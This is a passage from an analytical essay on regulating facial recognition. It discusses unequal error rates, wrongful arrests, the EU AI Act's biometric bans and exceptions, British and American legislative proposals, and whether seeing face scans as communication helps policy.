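A false match can put an innocent person in a police cell, and if the software makes more false matches for some groups, those groups suffer more of the harm. Better software would reduce both problems and let travellers and police keep a tool they find useful. Anyone with a good set of test photographs could also check whether the software had improved.

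"Gender Shades", a 2018 study of software that infers gender, provided the best-known evidence of unequal errors. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru gathered photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and ran them through products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. The worst product misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, while no product misclassified more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. According to Santo, computer scientists responded by calling for datasets with more photographs of Black and brown people, and Buolamwini wrote in 2019 that "full spectrum inclusion" could solve the bias.

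Those figures are now out of date, and the National Physical Laboratory's 2025 test of British police software is a better guide to how well software matches faces. At a threshold of 0.8, searches for women who were not in the database returned false matches about two and a half times as often as searches for men, but at 0.9 the gap disappeared. The gap therefore depended on a setting that the police control, and closing it would have lost them about 8% of the true matches. Engineers can offer a fairer system, but its owner has to accept fewer true matches, and British police chiefs dropped a higher threshold on the national database when forces complained.

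Testing for fairness also requires sensitive data, because developers can check whether software treats ethnic groups equally only if they know which group each test face belongs to. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amended the AI Act, allows companies to process such data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if synthetic or anonymised data would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

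Some activists reply that better accuracy for a group can also mean more surveillance of it. Santo cites Tawana Petty of the Detroit Community Technology Project, who has worked to keep marginalised communities out of view of police systems such as Project Green Light, the city's camera network. Even if error rates are equal across groups, a neighbourhood that police scan more will tend to have more false alerts. Suppose the software wrongly flags one in 10,000 people, whatever their race, and police scan 90,000 people in a mostly Black district and 10,000 in a mostly white one. They should expect nine false alerts in the first district and one in the second.

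Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 after facial recognition software matched him to a crime he did not commit. Santo describes this as possibly the first wrongful arrest involving such a system. People often cite the arrest as a reason to oppose the technology as a whole, but it only partly supports the activists' argument against improving accuracy, since better software might have spared Williams. Their argument is stronger for correct matches, because software that never made a mistake could still give police the name of everyone at a demonstration.

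Wrongful arrests have continued. Mills reports in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (2026) that the American Civil Liberties Union filed two lawsuits over false matches in 2026, one in Maryland and one in Florida. In 2023, police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Buolamwini points out in TIME's *The Face Is the Final Frontier of Privacy* (2023) that Woodruff did not fit the description a witness had given. An officer who compared her with that description could have caught the mistake, however good the software was.

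### Permitting some uses under strict conditions

Supporters of conditional use argue that finding an abducted child and tracking shoppers are too different for one rule to cover both. They say the law should name the purposes that justify a search and require approval from someone outside the police. The AI Act is the most detailed attempt to do this.

The text of the Act published by the Council of the European Union distinguishes verification from identification much as engineers do. It singles out "remote" biometric identification, which identifies people "without their active involvement", typically at a distance. A pedestrian who passes a police camera is not actively involved, unlike a guest who shakes their head for a hotel kiosk. The strictest rules on identification therefore apply when people do the least to take part.

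| Prohibited practice | Main exceptions |
| --- | --- |
| Live remote identification by police in publicly accessible places | Searches for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; specific and imminent threats to life or safety, and terrorist threats; suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
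| Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, politics, union membership, religion or philosophy, sexual orientation or sex life | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets; categorising biometric data in law enforcement |
| Building or expanding facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage | None |

The exceptions for live police identification apply only if a member state passes a law that allows them, and it may choose to be stricter. The police must assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system and get approval from a judge or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can start at once and request approval within 24 hours, but if it is refused, they must stop and delete everything. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. Nobody may rely solely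 on the system's output to make a decision that harms someone's legal position.

These conditions are demanding, but they cover less than the word "prohibited" might suggest. The ban on live identification does not apply to a detective who runs last week's footage through a database. Nor does it apply to a shop that scans its customers, although data protection law does. The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools. The list of forbidden inferences does not include gender, so that ban would not cover the kind of selfie check that the app Giggle used to keep men out. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the obligations on users, so those obligations do not apply to someone who looks up a stranger on a face search site, even if the ban on scraping applies to the company behind the site.

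The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025. But about a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under them. It describes enforcement as highly scattered, with several bodies in a single country responsible for different bans.

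The 2026 amendments kept the existing biometric bans and added bans on AI-generated sexual images. But they postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes remote identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition where the Act does not ban them. These rules require risk management, testing and representative training data. They were due to apply from August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. However, those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force that installs a system in late 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk rules apply.

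Britain is moving in the same direction. After a consultation from December 2025 to February 2026, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) set out plans for a law that would give police and other public bodies specific powers and duties. A new independent body would monitor compliance and enforce standards. In EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), Ward reported that the proposed Police Reform Bill would apply in England and Wales, with a separate code for businesses. Britain's biometrics commissioner supports the plan but wants lawmakers to spell out the safeguards.

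The government openly wants the technology to spread. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office credits it with helping to catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year, and the consultation response says the new framework will support the "adoption" of further surveillance technologies. Opponents can fairly object that such conditions serve to expand facial recognition, not to restrain it. Whether that is a defect depends on how strict the conditions turn out to be, and the government has so far published only high-level proposals.

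### Prohibiting some or all uses

The best argument for prohibition applies even when facial recognition makes no errors. Judging by their low false positive rate, the Metropolitan Police's live cameras scanned roughly three million faces in 2024–25, and only about 2,000 of those scans produced an alert. The system worked as intended for almost everyone else, but its accuracy doesn't address the objection to taking part in a police search every time one goes shopping. People could avoid the scan only by covering their faces or staying away.

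A right to refuse may also mean little in practice. In her TIME article, Buolamwini describes an airport gate agent who told her to step up to a camera while impatient passengers queued behind her. She knew she could opt out, but staff partly blocked a sign about biometric identity. When she said loudly that she wanted to opt out, the agent looked at her passport, let her board and went on directing other passengers to the camera.

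Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, surveyed 191 travellers that summer. Of these, 89% had seen no sign about facial recognition, and only 1.6%, about three people, said anyone had told them they could opt out. People who answer a campaign group's survey may not be typical travellers. But Delta's report that only 2% of passengers opted out of its trial is weak evidence of consent if most passengers didn't know they had a choice. Buolamwini, whose own research had done much to support the accuracy position, now argued that coerced consent must end "regardless of accuracy".

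In the United States, five members of Congress reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act on 25 September 2026. According to Mills, it would prohibit federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and require states to adopt matching bans to receive some grants. Kimery (2026), in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, reports that agencies could still use such systems with explicit authorisation from Congress, so the ban would not be absolute. The AI Act similarly allows police to use live identification only if a national law permits it, but the American bill would cover federal biometric surveillance systems in general.

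If facial recognition helps police find missing children or violent suspects, a ban would mean that some of them are not found. The Home Office's figure of thousands of arrests does not show how many of those people police would have caught anyway, but it is probably not all of them. The case for a ban is therefore strongest for uses that offer little benefit or whose problems no safeguard can fix. The clearest example is software that claims to infer people's character from their faces, because if faces do not reveal character, a judge's approval will not make the software more accurate. The case is weakest for phones that unlock by face, since the owner can choose a passcode instead.

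### What a communication view adds

If a face scan is an encounter, as Bucher's argument suggests, lawmakers should ask who sets its terms. One of those terms is the threshold, which most people would never think to ask about, even though it affects whether police come to their door because of a resemblance. An obvious rule would require public bodies to publish their thresholds, the resulting error rates for different groups, and any later changes. Under that rule, British police chiefs could still have lowered their threshold, but they would have had to defend the decision in public.

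People also need a way to refuse or contest a reading. A comparator offers no chance for the kind of repair Goffman described, so the institution that owns it has to supply one. At a minimum, the institution has to tell people when a scan has affected them and give a member of staff the authority to overrule the result. It should also offer another way through that doesn't punish people for using it. Buolamwini proposes a modest version of this, asking that gate agents tell every passenger aloud that they can opt out. The AI Act's rule against harmful decisions based solely on live identification also helps, though not much if the officer simply trusts the score.

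People should know what the software infers. Someone who looks into a camera to prove their identity has not agreed to have their mood judged, and cannot tell from the camera whether this is happening. The difference matters more if facial recognition is seen as communication than if it is seen as purely technical, because people adjust their faces to what they think is expected of them. A sensible rule would limit a system to the inference its owner has announced, which would also cover gender and other categories missing from the EU's list.

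These concerns don't strictly require a theory of communication. The AI Act already requires the European Commission, when it considers adding new uses to the high-risk list, to consider whether people can realistically opt out, how unequal the parties are in power and knowledge, and how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome. The Act's drafters seem to have reached similar concerns through fundamental rights and product safety. Bucher's idea that facial recognition is a form of communication gives a reason to treat these concerns together, as features of one encounter, but it probably adds few that lawyers had missed.

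### What a communication view leaves out

Much of what worries people about facial recognition happens before or after the encounter. Someone must first collect the stored photographs, and the people in them may never stand in front of the camera. Afterwards, the system's owner may keep or share the new pictures, or a thief may steal them. Buolamwini wants travellers to have the right to make airlines delete their face data. Analysing only the moment at the gate would not lead to this demand. She cites Facebook's deletion of a billion faceprints as evidence that such deletion is feasible.

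The argument also doesn't account for scale. A single scan on a London street matters little, and may not be communication if the pedestrian doesn't notice the camera, but three million scans change what the police can do. If communication were the test for regulation, lawmakers would regulate phones and kiosks closely and leave hidden cameras alone, which would be the wrong way round. The AI Act's definition of remote identification suggests a better use of the idea, which is to give people more legal protection when they have no part in the exchange.

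The word "communication" could also mislead, because it suggests that both sides take part, and a company could easily present taking part as agreement. Buolamwini says that US airlines and the Transportation Security Administration already cite the number of passengers scanned as a sign of public acceptance. Viewing facial recognition as communication also provides no way to weigh its benefits against its harms. For example, it doesn't help a judge decide how many missing children would justify scanning a railway station, which is the kind of question judges have to answer under the European rules.

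### Bucher's 2026 keynote

Bucher comes closest to saying how to respond to flawed systems in the abstract of *Anarchitectures of the digital*, a keynote lecture on 7 May 2026. Bucher (2026) observes that people usually try to repair broken digital systems ("fix the algorithm, align the AI, mitigate bias"). She questions that impulse and asks what happens when the terms a system was built on are "not worth preserving". Her model is the artist Gordon Matta-Clark, whose 1970s "anarchitecture" involved cutting into buildings to reveal their hidden structure. She proposes that cutting into algorithmic systems might likewise expose the social and political logic within them.

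The lecture was about learning and generative AI, and the abstract does not mention facial recognition. Applied to face scans, its scepticism about repair counts most directly against the hope that better training data will be enough. The abstract presents cutting as a method of inquiry, not as legislation, and Matta-Clark's cuts were a way of seeing how a building worked. Bucher's mention of "unbuilding" and of limits that may be worth protecting is therefore not enough to count her among the supporters of a ban. A cut in this sense could be as small as Buolamwini's refusal at the gate, which showed that an agent holding a passport could do the camera's job in a few seconds.
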